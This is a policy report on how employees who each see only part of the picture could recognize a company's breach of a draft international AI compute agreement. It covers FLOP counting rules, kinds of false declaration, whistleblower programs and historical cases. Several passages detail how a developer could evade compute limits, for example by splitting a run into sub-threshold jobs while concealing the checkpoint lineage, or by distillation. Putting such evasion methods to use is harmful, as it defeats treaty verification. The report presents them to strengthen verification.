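# Helping AI company staff recognize a treaty breach when each sees only part of it

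## What an AI agreement might require and why verifiers would rely on staff

In an international agreement on AI, states would promise to restrict AI development or to declare it to one another. The agreement might cap the computation a company may use to train a model. It might also require companies and governments to file declarations of the chips they own, the models they train and the purpose of the work. No binding agreement of this kind is in force. One would need a verifier, a body or state that checks whether each party complies, and the verifier would want to hear from the people who do the work.

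Those people may not know that anything is wrong. In one invented case, an engineer at an AI company runs a training job that inspectors have approved. A technician follows a work order to install new chips in a second building. A manager, relying on what another department said, files a declaration that the new chips only run finished models for customers. A few weeks later, the company uses those chips to continue training the engineer's model. The model's total training now exceeds the cap, and the declaration is false. The three employees have together carried out a breach that none of them had reason to suspect.

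All three are insiders, meaning employees or contractors whose work brings them into contact with the regulated activity. Each has a partial view, meaning that they know some facts about a breach but lack the other facts or the rules that would show it to be one.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but they have not agreed on a limit that a verifier could check. They held an AI dialogue in September (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026) and then agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). They also discussed superintelligence,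 apparently without defining it. The US government says both leaders believe that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI. Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that voluntary pauses will not solve the problem if they are isolated and nobody can verify them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). At a summit in Barbados in November, he asked member states to create a multilateral framework for AI risks by next year, with independent oversight. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that request and noted that technology executives had signed an agreement, mainly about self-regulation, at a meeting with Trump in September.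 A day after the Barbados speech, Guterres told the Security Council that states need common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

None of this sets a binding compute threshold, meaning a total amount of computation above which a developer may not train a model, needs approval to train it, or must declare the training. Any account of what staff would need to know about such a threshold therefore has to start from a draft agreement.

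### A draft with specific limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a proposed agreement with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it can be done safely. They concede that the political will is missing and that their numbers are best guesses. But the rules are precise enough to show what a breach would look like, so they make a good illustration, whatever one thinks of the policy.

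The draft measures the computation used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations by a chip. It has its own rule for counting operations at different levels of numerical precision. It measures groups of chips in H100-equivalents, named after a data center chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Size | Rule in the draft |
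|---|---|---|
| Training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Post-training: further training of a model after its main training, or any training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training run within those limits | Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs a report in advance, written approval and approved methods; open to monitoring |
| Training run | Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
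| Group of AI chips in one place or networked together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

Before training a model in the monitored band, a company would have to hand over all its training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve in writing. Governments would also have to file a register of their large chip clusters, with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. They would have to update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. The draft would therefore create many records that someone could compare with the facts, if they had access to both.

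In the invented case, suppose inspectors approved the engineer's job at 7 × 10^23 FLOP, and the chips in the second building added 5 × 10^23. If the two jobs count as one training run, the total is 1.2 × 10^24, which breaks the ban. If the later job counts as post-training, it alone is five times the post-training limit. The company is in breach either way, but the engineer saw only a job that was under the limit and had written approval.

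A forbidden run would not look unusual to people in the industry either. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the ban a little below the state of the art at the time, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about 3 × 10^24, would have broken it. Staff also could not recognize a forbidden run by its duration, which depends on the number of chips. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip efficiency, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, 1,000 would need about 12 days, and 100,000 would need under three hours, which is less than one technician's shift.

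The head of the draft's technical body may also change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, and the change lasts thirty days unless the governing council extends it. The technical body may exempt activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, including runs above 10^24 FLOP. An employee who knows only the original threshold could therefore miss a breach or report a lawful run.

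Under the draft, credible information can lead to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Each country can receive at most 20 of these a year, so a mistaken report could waste one. The council must also approve each inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Read literally, the draft would therefore require the consent of a company's own government to inspect an American or Chinese company. A vague suspicion is unlikely to lead to an inspection.

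### Declared and undeclared activity

A company can break such an agreement in the open or in secret, and staff matter much more in the second case. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides the verifier's job along the same line. For declared activity, the verifier has to confirm that the work happened as declared and that the declared work complies with the rules. For undeclared activity, it has to confirm that known data centers did no large-scale work beyond what their owners declared, and that no large hidden clusters exist.

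If a company truthfully declares a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the verifier can identify the breach without an informant. Insiders become valuable when declarations are false or missing, and which insiders could help depends on how the company cheats. If it misdescribes how it trained a model, the researchers who contributed to the model could notice. If it hides a whole cluster, the possible witnesses include construction crews, maintenance and security staff, chip and energy suppliers, and people in finance and procurement. Baker and colleagues add that a rational cheat would choose the route with the lowest risk of detection, so the whole system is only as strong as the weakest of the four checks. A verifier's program aimed only at AI researchers would therefore leave an obvious route open.

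### Six layers of verification, three of them human

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. By a layer they mean a set of similar methods that could, if fully built, carry out all four checks without help from the others. Three of the layers are technical:

- security features inside AI chips, which could keep traces of what the chips did;
- network taps, which would intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work;
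- sensors outside the chips, measuring things such as power use, so that the verifier can estimate how much computation took place and whether the declared work accounts for it.

The other three depend on people. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) defines a whistleblower program as a central office for a whole industry that receives, processes and investigates tips, and offers incentives such as payment or protection. Interviews let the verifier question staff, who may reveal a breach without meaning to. National intelligence agencies can recruit sources and intercept communications, with or without the other side's cooperation.

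A large practical advantage of the human layers is that they could start soon. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The strongest network taps would require engineers to redesign hardware next to the chips, and precise sensing might take one device per chip, or millions in total. A whistleblower office needs staff, money and a secure place to talk. In the first years of an agreement, then, verifiers might have to rely on people for much of the verification.

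Other proposals also favor using whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programs "very useful" for checking whether another country has hidden chips, at every cluster size from 16 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They rate the programs lower for a government's search of its own territory, as somewhat useful but not something to rely on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, sorted by an informal judgment of priority, and whistleblowers come first among the ways to find covert projects.

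### How many people would know?

The main argument for relying on staff is that large AI projects typically involve hundreds of people, who would find it hard to collude without a leak. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers name in their technical reports and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. In a similar count, Scher and colleagues found 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, 559 for Llama 3, 470 for GPT-5, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2. (The two figures for Llama 3 differ, perhaps because Baker and colleagues left out external collaborators.) Such lists probably omit many possible witnesses, including the people who build and maintain data centers.

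DeepSeek-V3's workforce of around 200 is probably a better guide to a breach near the draft agreement's limit than Gemini's thousand or more, since DeepSeek-V3 used only about three times the forbidden amount of computation. Baker and colleagues had larger projects in mind, which use thousands of chips for several months. They doubt that the human layers would work well against small-scale use of AI, which needs few people.

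The number may also be falling. Scher expects that by the time an agreement enters into force, AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research and development, and perhaps all of it. Baker and colleagues respond to the same worry that some leaders, people who oversee deployed systems, and staff who build and maintain data centers would probably remain. This helps only partly, because the data center staff would never see the training code or the declaration.

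Baker and colleagues also worry that a violator might confine the breach to a small group of carefully vetted people and keep them under watch. With enough loyalty and compartmentalization (giving each person only the information their task requires), everyone who knew about the breach might lie.

Compartmentalization reduces the number of people who could knowingly report a breach by more than this suggests. The argument from collusion assumes that the people involved know what they are hiding. Suppose 200 people work on a forbidden run and ten of them understand that it is forbidden. The company then has to keep only those ten quiet, which is manageable, because the other 190 do not know there is a violation to report. Baker and colleagues partly recognize this problem. They note that an employee who is unaware of a violation may still know something that contradicts the company's declarations,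 and they suggest letting staff view the relevant declarations in private. The 190 can help the verifier only if someone can connect what they know to a rule.

### Observation, recognition and willingness

A verifier will get a useful report only if an insider observes something relevant to the breach, recognizes that it matters, and is willing to report it. If any of these conditions isn't met, the verifier gets no report and can't tell from outside which one failed.

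A hypothetical example shows why recognition matters. Suppose 60 of the 200 people on the forbidden run observe a relevant fact. If one in twenty of them recognizes its importance, three people know they have something to report, and if a third of those are willing to report it, the verifier receives one report. Doubling willingness would produce two reports, while raising recognition to one in four, with willingness unchanged, would produce five. The real rates are unknown, and a better-informed workforce would also send more false alarms. But where very few staff recognize the importance of what they see, rewards and protection for reporting would add few reports.

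Most advice on whistleblowing is about people's willingness to report. Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers from cases between 1978 and 2020 and found that between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. They mainly recommend financial rewards, protection, anonymity, and enough staff and money to process tips. They also found that at least 90% had "complete" knowledge of the wrongdoing, meaning awareness of its general scope and nature.

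The figure is better evidence that people seldom come forward until they understand what they have seen than that recognition is easy. Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, and they acknowledge that the sample contains only people who tipped successfully. It could not have included someone who noticed an odd work order but never learned what it was for. One recommendation partly addresses the problem of recognition by having the office advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. This would help an employee who already has a suspicion.

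The draft agreement has the same gap. Its Article X protects people who in good faith provide credible information about violations, including "falsification of declarations". It covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, forbids retaliation, voids non-disclosure agreements that would prevent a report, and offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These protections address people's willingness to report. The closest provision on recognizing a violation is in Article IX, which requires each government to create or empower an agency that explains to researchers which kinds of research the agreement restricts. The draft has no similar provision for telling engineers, technicians or managers how a breach of the compute limits or a false declaration would look from where they work.

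## Why a compute limit or a false declaration cannot be checked from one desk

A compute threshold applies to a total that few people see in their ordinary work. To calculate it, someone has to multiply four quantities, add up every job that trained the same model, and know which kinds of computation the agreement counts. In a large company, different people usually have this information. An employee can recognize a false declaration only by knowing both the facts and what the company told the verifier.

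### The formula for a training run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret parts of the EU's AI Act, give a formula for the computation in a training run:

Total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It stays well below 100% because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another.

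Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100. At 40% utilization, the chips together perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second. They reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Scher and colleagues estimate about 12 days for the same number of chips, which implies that each chip achieves about 10^15 FLOP per second in practice, two and a half times the rate assumed here. So an employee who knew only that 1,000 chips had spent three weeks training one model could not tell whether the company had crossed the limit.

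Now suppose the company splits the same training into six five-day jobs. Each job after the first starts from the previous job's checkpoint, or saved copy of the model. Each uses about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and the company files each as a separate run. All six filings are far below the limit, but the total is about 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP.

Under the draft, inspectors would receive six requests for approval, each for about a sixth of the limit. To get them approved, the company has to hide that each job continues the one before. If it admitted this, the draft would forbid the training, whether the later jobs counted as part of one run or as post-training. So the company can report the size of every job truthfully and lie only about what each one starts from.

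It could also split the training more finely. At this speed, 1,000 chips take just under seven hours to perform 10^22 FLOP, and the draft requires no oversight of runs smaller than that. A little over a hundred overnight jobs would complete the same training without any filing. The chips would still have to be in a monitored facility, so inspectors might ask what they were running every night. But a series of jobs is not suspicious in itself, because large training runs often stop and resume when hardware fails or another team needs the chips.

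### Who knows which part

The table shows how a large company might divide this knowledge. A scheduler administrator runs the software that assigns jobs to chips.

| Insider | Number of chips | Peak speed | Utilization | Duration | Which jobs trained the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer running one job | For that job | Yes | For that job | For that job | Knows which checkpoint the job loaded, but perhaps not its history |
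| Data center technician | In one building | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scheduler administrator | For every job | Yes | Rarely | For every job | Only if job names or file locations show it |
| Manager | Planned number | Perhaps | Assumed in the budget | Planned dates | Often, from the project plan |

The scheduler administrator comes closest to seeing the total. Scheduling software records chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they were in use, and the six jobs add up to 720,000. Whether that exceeds the limit depends on utilization. The chips would reach 10^24 FLOP after about 556,000 chip-hours at 50% utilization, or about 926,000 at 30%. Even an administrator who had correctly guessed that all six jobs belonged together would need the utilization figure to tell whether the company had broken the limit.

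People who work on the model itself can reach the total by another route, which requires no knowledge of chips. For many language models, the European Commission accepts an approximation:

Total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. If the model in the example has 20 billion parameters, each job trains it on 1.44 trillion tokens. An engineer who sees one job would calculate 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP and conclude that everything was in order. A member of the data team who knew that the model had gone through all 8.64 trillion tokens could work out that it was over the limit, without ever entering a data center. (The approximation assumes that the model uses all its parameters on every token. Many recent models use only some of them, and then the employee would need to know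 how many.)

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends that companies report both estimates so that a regulator can check whether they disagree. A company that falsified its chip records would then have to falsify its token counts to match, and different employees could notice each change.

Measurement error makes it harder to prove that a company lied about its compute. The European Commission lets companies use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. If an agreement copied that margin, a company could report 8 × 10^23 FLOP in good faith for a model that had used 1.04 × 10^24. An insider who proved the true total would show that the company broke the limit, but not that it lied.

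In a company that obeys the rules, somebody knows the total. The Commission expects companies to estimate it before the main training run begins and to keep tracking it afterwards. Erben and colleagues argue that nobody commits so much money to computing without planning, and suggest that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before final pre-training (the main stage of training) begins that a model will pass a threshold. The people who approve computing budgets are therefore among the most likely to know about a breach in advance. But a company that intended to cheat would have good reason to split the budget the same way it splits the jobs.

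### Which computation counts

Even an employee who had the compute figures for every job would need to know which ones to add. The EU and California both include counting rules in their AI regulation, though neither forbids large training runs. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which brings extra duties. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

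The European Commission counts all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. California's one-sentence definition covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

| Computation | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning: training a model on attempts at tasks that receive scores | Counts | Counts |
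| Training a separate reward model to give those scores | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data (training data written by a model) that stays private | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training the larger "teacher" model that a smaller one learns to imitate (distillation) | Excluded | Not mentioned |
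| Fine-tuning the company's own earlier model | Counts, added to the earlier total | Counts, added to the earlier total |
| Work repeated after a crash | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

These differences can decide whether a model is over a limit. A company might use 8 × 10^23 FLOP for a model's main training, 1 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^23 to generate private synthetic data, of which it keeps one sample in ten. Under the EU's rules, the total is 1.1 × 10^24, which is over the draft agreement's limit of 10^24. Under a literal reading of California's sentence, the total is 9 × 10^23, which is below the limit. If the model also learned from a teacher model that had used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a rule that included teachers would give 3.1 × 10^24.

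The share of synthetic data in this example is high but realistic. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind, estimates that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of its pre-training budget, and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

An engineer who trained the model would probably get the EU total wrong. The engineer sees the finished dataset, and only the people who ran the data generation know that nine-tenths of the output was discarded. Counting only the kept samples would give 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under the limit. Some companies may not keep track either. An industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, argues against having to count this computation at all, on the grounds that the effort spent on generating data has no direct connection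 to the data that ends up in training.

Restarts matter when a total is close to the limit. A job that crashes resumes from its last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. A total based on chip-hours includes the repeated work, while one based on parameters and tokens omits it unless someone adds it. If repeated work made up 5% of the six-job total, omitting it would bring the total down to about 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the limit.

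Distillation leaves a larger gap. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that preserved 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation. Curl (2025) warns in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that a developer could escape SB 53 by distilling a large model into a smaller one below the threshold, unless officials decide to count the teacher's computation. Erben and colleagues propose, as one check, investigating models that perform unusually well for the computation their developers report. Distillation weakens this check because a distilled model would stand out in the same way even if its developer had reported everything correctly.

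When a model is fine-tuned, it can be unclear whose total the computation counts toward. Under the European Commission's approach, anything a company does to its own model after the start of main training belongs to the same model, so the total keeps growing. A different company that modifies the model normally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original training did. Suppose a second company spends 9 × 10^23 FLOP on a model that took 3 × 10^24 to train. That is less than a third, so the company would not normally become a provider under the EU guidelines, but it would have used nine times the 10^23 FLOP that the draft agreement allows for post-training.

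The second company may also be unable to find out the original total. Curl notes that Alibaba did not disclose how much computation it used to train Qwen, a family of models that anyone can download and adapt. Even the most senior employee of a company that fine-tunes Qwen could not look the number up, though they might be able to estimate it.

The rules can also change. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, with the first report due by January 1, 2027. It directs the department to favor definitions that people outside the company can verify. Erben and colleagues point out that every new definition gives developers a reason to move computation into whatever it leaves out. Staff would then see a lot of computing power go into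 work that looks like a way around the limit but might be legal.

### Four kinds of false declaration

Employees who know exactly what their company did may not know what it declared. In the EU, a company whose model passes the compute threshold reports the total to the European Commission, to two significant figures and with an explanation of the method. The Commission commits to keeping the data it collects through supervision confidential. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, covering items such as its languages, intended uses and risk assessments, but the report does not have to state how much computation was used to train the model. Neither law ensures that an engineer can find a published figure to compare with their own.

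A declaration can be false in at least four ways, and different knowledge exposes each.

| Falsehood | Example | What an insider might know | What the insider would also need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The company leaves a second building's chips off its register | A technician installed them | That the register does not list them |
| Wrong quantity | The company reports a fifth of the computation it used | A scheduler administrator has the chip-hours | The reported total and the counting rule |
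| Wrong purpose | The company says that chips serve customers, but they are training a model | An engineer's job on those chips is changing the model's parameters | The declared use of those chips |
| Wrong lineage | The company says that a job trains a new model, but it continues an earlier one | An engineer saw the job load a checkpoint | The declared starting point |

An omission is hard to confirm because the technician has to show that the chips appear nowhere in the register. Reading one page is not enough, since the chips could be on another page or under a subsidiary's name. The technician would need to search the whole register by address or serial number, or ask someone who can. Some omissions are also lawful. For example, the draft agreement does not require small groups of chips to be in declared facilities.

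A large lie about a quantity is easier to catch than a small one because staff can notice it without precise knowledge. If the company reported 2 × 10^23 FLOP for the work that the scheduler administrator recorded as 720,000 chip-hours, the chips would have run at less than 8% of their peak speed for a month. An administrator who saw the reported figure would know that something was wrong without knowing the true utilization, although there might be an innocent explanation, such as a machine that was reserved but idle. If the company had reported 9 × 10^23 FLOP, the administrator would have no reason to doubt it.

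When a company falsely declares the purpose of its computation, an engineer or anyone else with access to the code can tell whether it is training a model or serving customers, because only training changes the model's parameters. The two can look alike to people who see only the hardware. Erben and colleagues note that newer training methods rely heavily on the kind of computation that companies use to run finished models, because the model has to produce many answers before it can learn from them. A technician who watched power use or network traffic might therefore see nothing inconsistent with serving customers.

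The only sign of a false lineage declaration can be the model's error at the start of training. A language model trained from scratch predicts text almost at random for the first few minutes, so its error is very high, while one that continues from a checkpoint starts with a low error. An engineer on the fourth of the six jobs would see immediately that the model had already had a lot of training, but would have no reason to find this odd, since most jobs of this kind start from an existing model. The low error becomes evidence only when compared with a filing that describes the job as a new model. The company could also tell the engineer that the checkpoint came from an older model that inspectors had already approved.

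Under the European Commission's rules, a company that builds a model from existing parameters, or merges several models into one, must include the computation used to produce those parameters or models in the new model's total. A false statement about a model's origins can therefore remove most of its computation from the declared total, even if the rest of the declaration is correct.

Someone can also sign a false declaration honestly, like the manager in the earlier invented case who relied on another department. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's frontier models, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An agreement with a similar exemption would leave an employee unsure whether a false figure was a violation, because that would depend on what the signer knew. This matters less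 to a verifier, because a wrong declaration still means there are chips or training runs the verifier does not know about.

### Labels for the purpose of the work

A declaration of purpose is easy to check if it only has to distinguish training a model from running a finished one, but several proposals from November 2026 would require finer distinctions. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. The reports are meant to help slow AI development by letting competitors and governments see whether a company that promised to slow down has done so.

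*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a compute limit could work. The company logs every job, with the chip-hours it used, the person or account that started it, the type of chip, and the data or model involved. It sorts the jobs into capabilities work and other work, with help from AI and human reviewers. It then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an auditor checks them. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities work takes up 66% of a company's computing power before the company slows down and 20% after. A company under pressure to make that change could either move computing power to other work or relabel capabilities jobs as other work.

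Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on what AI systems can do, even if it also makes them safer. They admit that "it's hard to give a crisp definition of this" and that there are many edge cases, but argue that the exact boundary doesn't matter as long as companies cannot use the other categories to make large advances in capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, similarly consider the boundaries too fuzzy for any definition to capture which activities will actually improve capabilities. They would rather include too much than too little, and they want a definition that reasonable experts would largely agree on.

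A rough boundary may be good enough for an auditor who sees the whole log, but it is much harder for an employee who sees one job to apply. For example, a team might run a model on thousands of programming problems to measure its performance, and accurately label the work as testing. A month later, another team might train the next model on the successful answers. The computation would then have contributed to capabilities, though nobody on the testing team had done or seen anything new. Dean and Larsen anticipate part of this problem, since their log would record whether a model's output feeds into training, but the people who could tell that an entry was wrong are those who assemble the training data.

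A broad definition makes wrong labels easier for staff to recognize. If any effect on capabilities is enough, an employee who knows of one can say that the label is wrong without weighing the job's benefits for safety against its benefits for capabilities. But honest companies would mislabel many jobs under so broad a rule, so a verifier who invited reports of wrong labels could expect many that were not signs of cheating.

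Dean and Larsen also suggest that each disclosure describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random but weighted toward larger projects. Employees on those projects would then have a public description of their own work, which they otherwise lack, and could see at once if it was false.

Lifland acknowledges that a company could still do forbidden work on computing power that the auditors do not monitor. Dean and Larsen believe that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. For a company with 100,000 chips, that would be 6,000 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in about five days at the speed assumed above. Such disclosures could therefore show whether a company had halved its research but still miss a run that broke the draft agreement's limit.

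### Limits on what a model can do

An agreement could instead limit how capable a model may be. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's leaders proposed limits in November 2026 on how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as a suggested measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A limit would set the lowest perplexity a model may have.

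This would change who could recognize a breach. Developers train language models to reduce the logarithm of perplexity, and engineers watch that number throughout the run. Even with the run split into six jobs, an engineer on the last one could see a forbidden result on the screen without knowing how many chips the company had used, how long the earlier jobs had taken or which computation counted.

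The number on the screen would not by itself show whether the company had breached the agreement, though, because perplexity depends on the text the model has to predict and on how the developer divides that text into tokens. The agreement would have to specify a test, and the company would have to run it. An engineer who saw only the company's internal figure would need to know how it related to the official one. The company could also restrict the test results to a small evaluation team, or never run the test on its best model.

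If a verifier relied on perplexity alone, technicians, electricians and chip suppliers would lose most of their value as witnesses, because nothing about a building or a power bill shows how well a model predicts text. The verifier would depend on a smaller group, whom a company could vet more easily. A breach would also be discovered later, since a company can plan its computation in advance but learns a model's perplexity only by training it.

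Perplexity also misses some gains in ability. Erben and colleagues find a strong link between computation and prediction during pre-training, but they also say that later training can greatly improve particular skills with relatively little computation. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which it believes was based on GPT-4o. The score on a test of difficult science questions rose from 48% to 77% with more time to reason and additional training that probably used less than a tenth of the original computation. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected to OpenAI's measure on similar grounds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and added that it would be easy to game. An engineer could see a model get much better at dangerous tasks while its perplexity stayed within the limit.

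Some proposals restrict how companies use capable models rather than whether they may train them. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) discusses a freeze, which bars a company from using models above a chosen capability level for AI research, and a lag, which lets its researchers use only models at least a certain number of months old. Almost everyone in a research department knows which model they work with. Few would know its measured capability, but many could find out when the company trained it, so staff could recognize a breach of the lag much more easily than a breach of the freeze.

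## What earlier cases show about insiders who held only part of the picture

No one has yet broken an AI agreement of this kind, so the evidence about partial views comes from other fields. Beri and Baker compiled 30 cases, which are the closest thing to a dataset, but everyone in it reported. Four older cases, in which many people each handled part of something hidden, give a better idea of what stops people from recognizing it.

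### What the 30 whistleblowers knew

Beri and Baker typically spent an hour and a half to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields mostly from interviews and news reports. At least 27 of the whistleblowers had "complete" knowledge of the wrongdoing, but the standard was modest. Someone who knew that a company was committing mass fraud met it even if they didn't know how much money was involved.

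The whistleblowers tended to have jobs that gave them a wide view. About 80% of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives, and at least a third of the whole sample were executives, perhaps because executives have the most access to information. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. The typical person in the sample was therefore more like the manager in the invented case than the technician.

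Showing that partial knowledge suppresses reporting requires knowing how many people understood the wrongdoing and how many had only a partial view. Suppose 27 reports came from people who understood and three from people with a partial view. If every organization had ten people in each group, those who understood were nine times as likely to report. If every organization had ten people who understood and 190 with a partial view, those who understood were 171 times as likely to report. If nine people understood for every one with a partial view, both groups reported at the same rate. Beri and Baker collected some information about colleagues who stayed silent, but it was too sparse and imprecise to publish.

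Two other features of the sample probably push the figure up. A tip based on partial knowledge is easier to ignore, so the person who gives it is less likely to become a famous whistleblower. And a person who started with one strange invoice and investigated for months would presumably count as having complete knowledge.

The dates weakly suggest that recognizing wrongdoing takes longer than deciding to report it. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, while ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date lasted a median of three years. But those three years include some time after the first report, because many whistleblowers had to report more than once.

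### Oak Ridge: workers who knew there was a secret

During the Second World War, about 10,000 young women in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, operated the machines that enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls* describes a plant with 1,152 of these machines, called calutrons, which separated the lighter form of uranium from the heavier one. The women watched meters and adjusted dials. Managers told them only that the work was vital to the war effort (Lantero, 2018, *Five Fast Facts About the "Calutron Girls"*). Most of them did not know what they were working on until August 6, 1945, when the government announced the bombing.

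This was a secret government program and broke no agreement, but it shows that many people can do skilled work without understanding its purpose. The women working as operators beat a group of scientists in a contest because they called a supervisor when something went wrong, while the scientists tried to work out the cause. Management therefore lost little by keeping the women ignorant.

The operators knew there was a secret, and keeping it from them took effort. Censors read the town's letters, and several women recalled that coworkers who asked too many questions disappeared from their jobs.

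Knowing the field did not necessarily help. The Marginalian (2013), in a review of Denise Kiernan's history *The Girls of Atomic City*, mentions a chemist who analyzed material from one of the reactors. She knew that the work was atomic but had too little information to understand the whole project. Her position was closer to that of an AI engineer, who knows what training a model involves but may not know what the company is working toward.

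The comparison is limited because the public had never heard of an atomic bomb, the country was at war, and the workers had no outside office to ask. AI staff under an agreement would at least know that some training runs are forbidden.

### Malaysia: workers with a believable explanation

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, supplied other countries with centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. In 2001 one of his associates, the Dubai businessman Buhary Tahir, brought an order for centrifuge parts to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian factory with about 30 permanent staff. The parts would end up in Libya. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published an account of what the staff saw and believed.

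SCOPE's staff thought they were making parts for the oil and gas industry in Dubai, which made sense because its parent company served that industry. The parts were made of aluminum that nobody needed a license to buy, and all four shipments went to Dubai. The police found no document showing that SCOPE had sent anything to Libya.

Tahir had sent the factory a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, who took back the drawings of each component as soon as the staff had finished making it. Many employees also said that Tinner erased the technical drawings from the factory's computer. This was odd, but the staff accepted Tinner's explanation that he was protecting trade secrets.

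More technical training might not have helped SCOPE's staff. The company had not made the rotating parts that a centrifuge depends on, and even specialists at Malaysia's nuclear licensing board and nuclear research institute found it difficult to confirm from police photographs that the parts it did make belonged to a centrifuge. The police concluded that to recognize them, a person would first have to know that a secret network was supplying Libya.

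The quantities were slightly more revealing. The shipment that investigators later seized included 2,208 casings, 2,208 pumps and 2,208 crash rings. Someone who saw all the packing lists could have guessed that the customer was building more than 2,000 copies of the same machine, but not what the machine was.

Foreign intelligence agencies knew the missing fact. According to a press account in OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, the CIA had penetrated the factory, and satellites tracked the shipment. In October 2003, authorities in the Italian port of Taranto seized five containers bound for Libya. The CIA and Britain's MI6 approached the Malaysian police about five weeks later.

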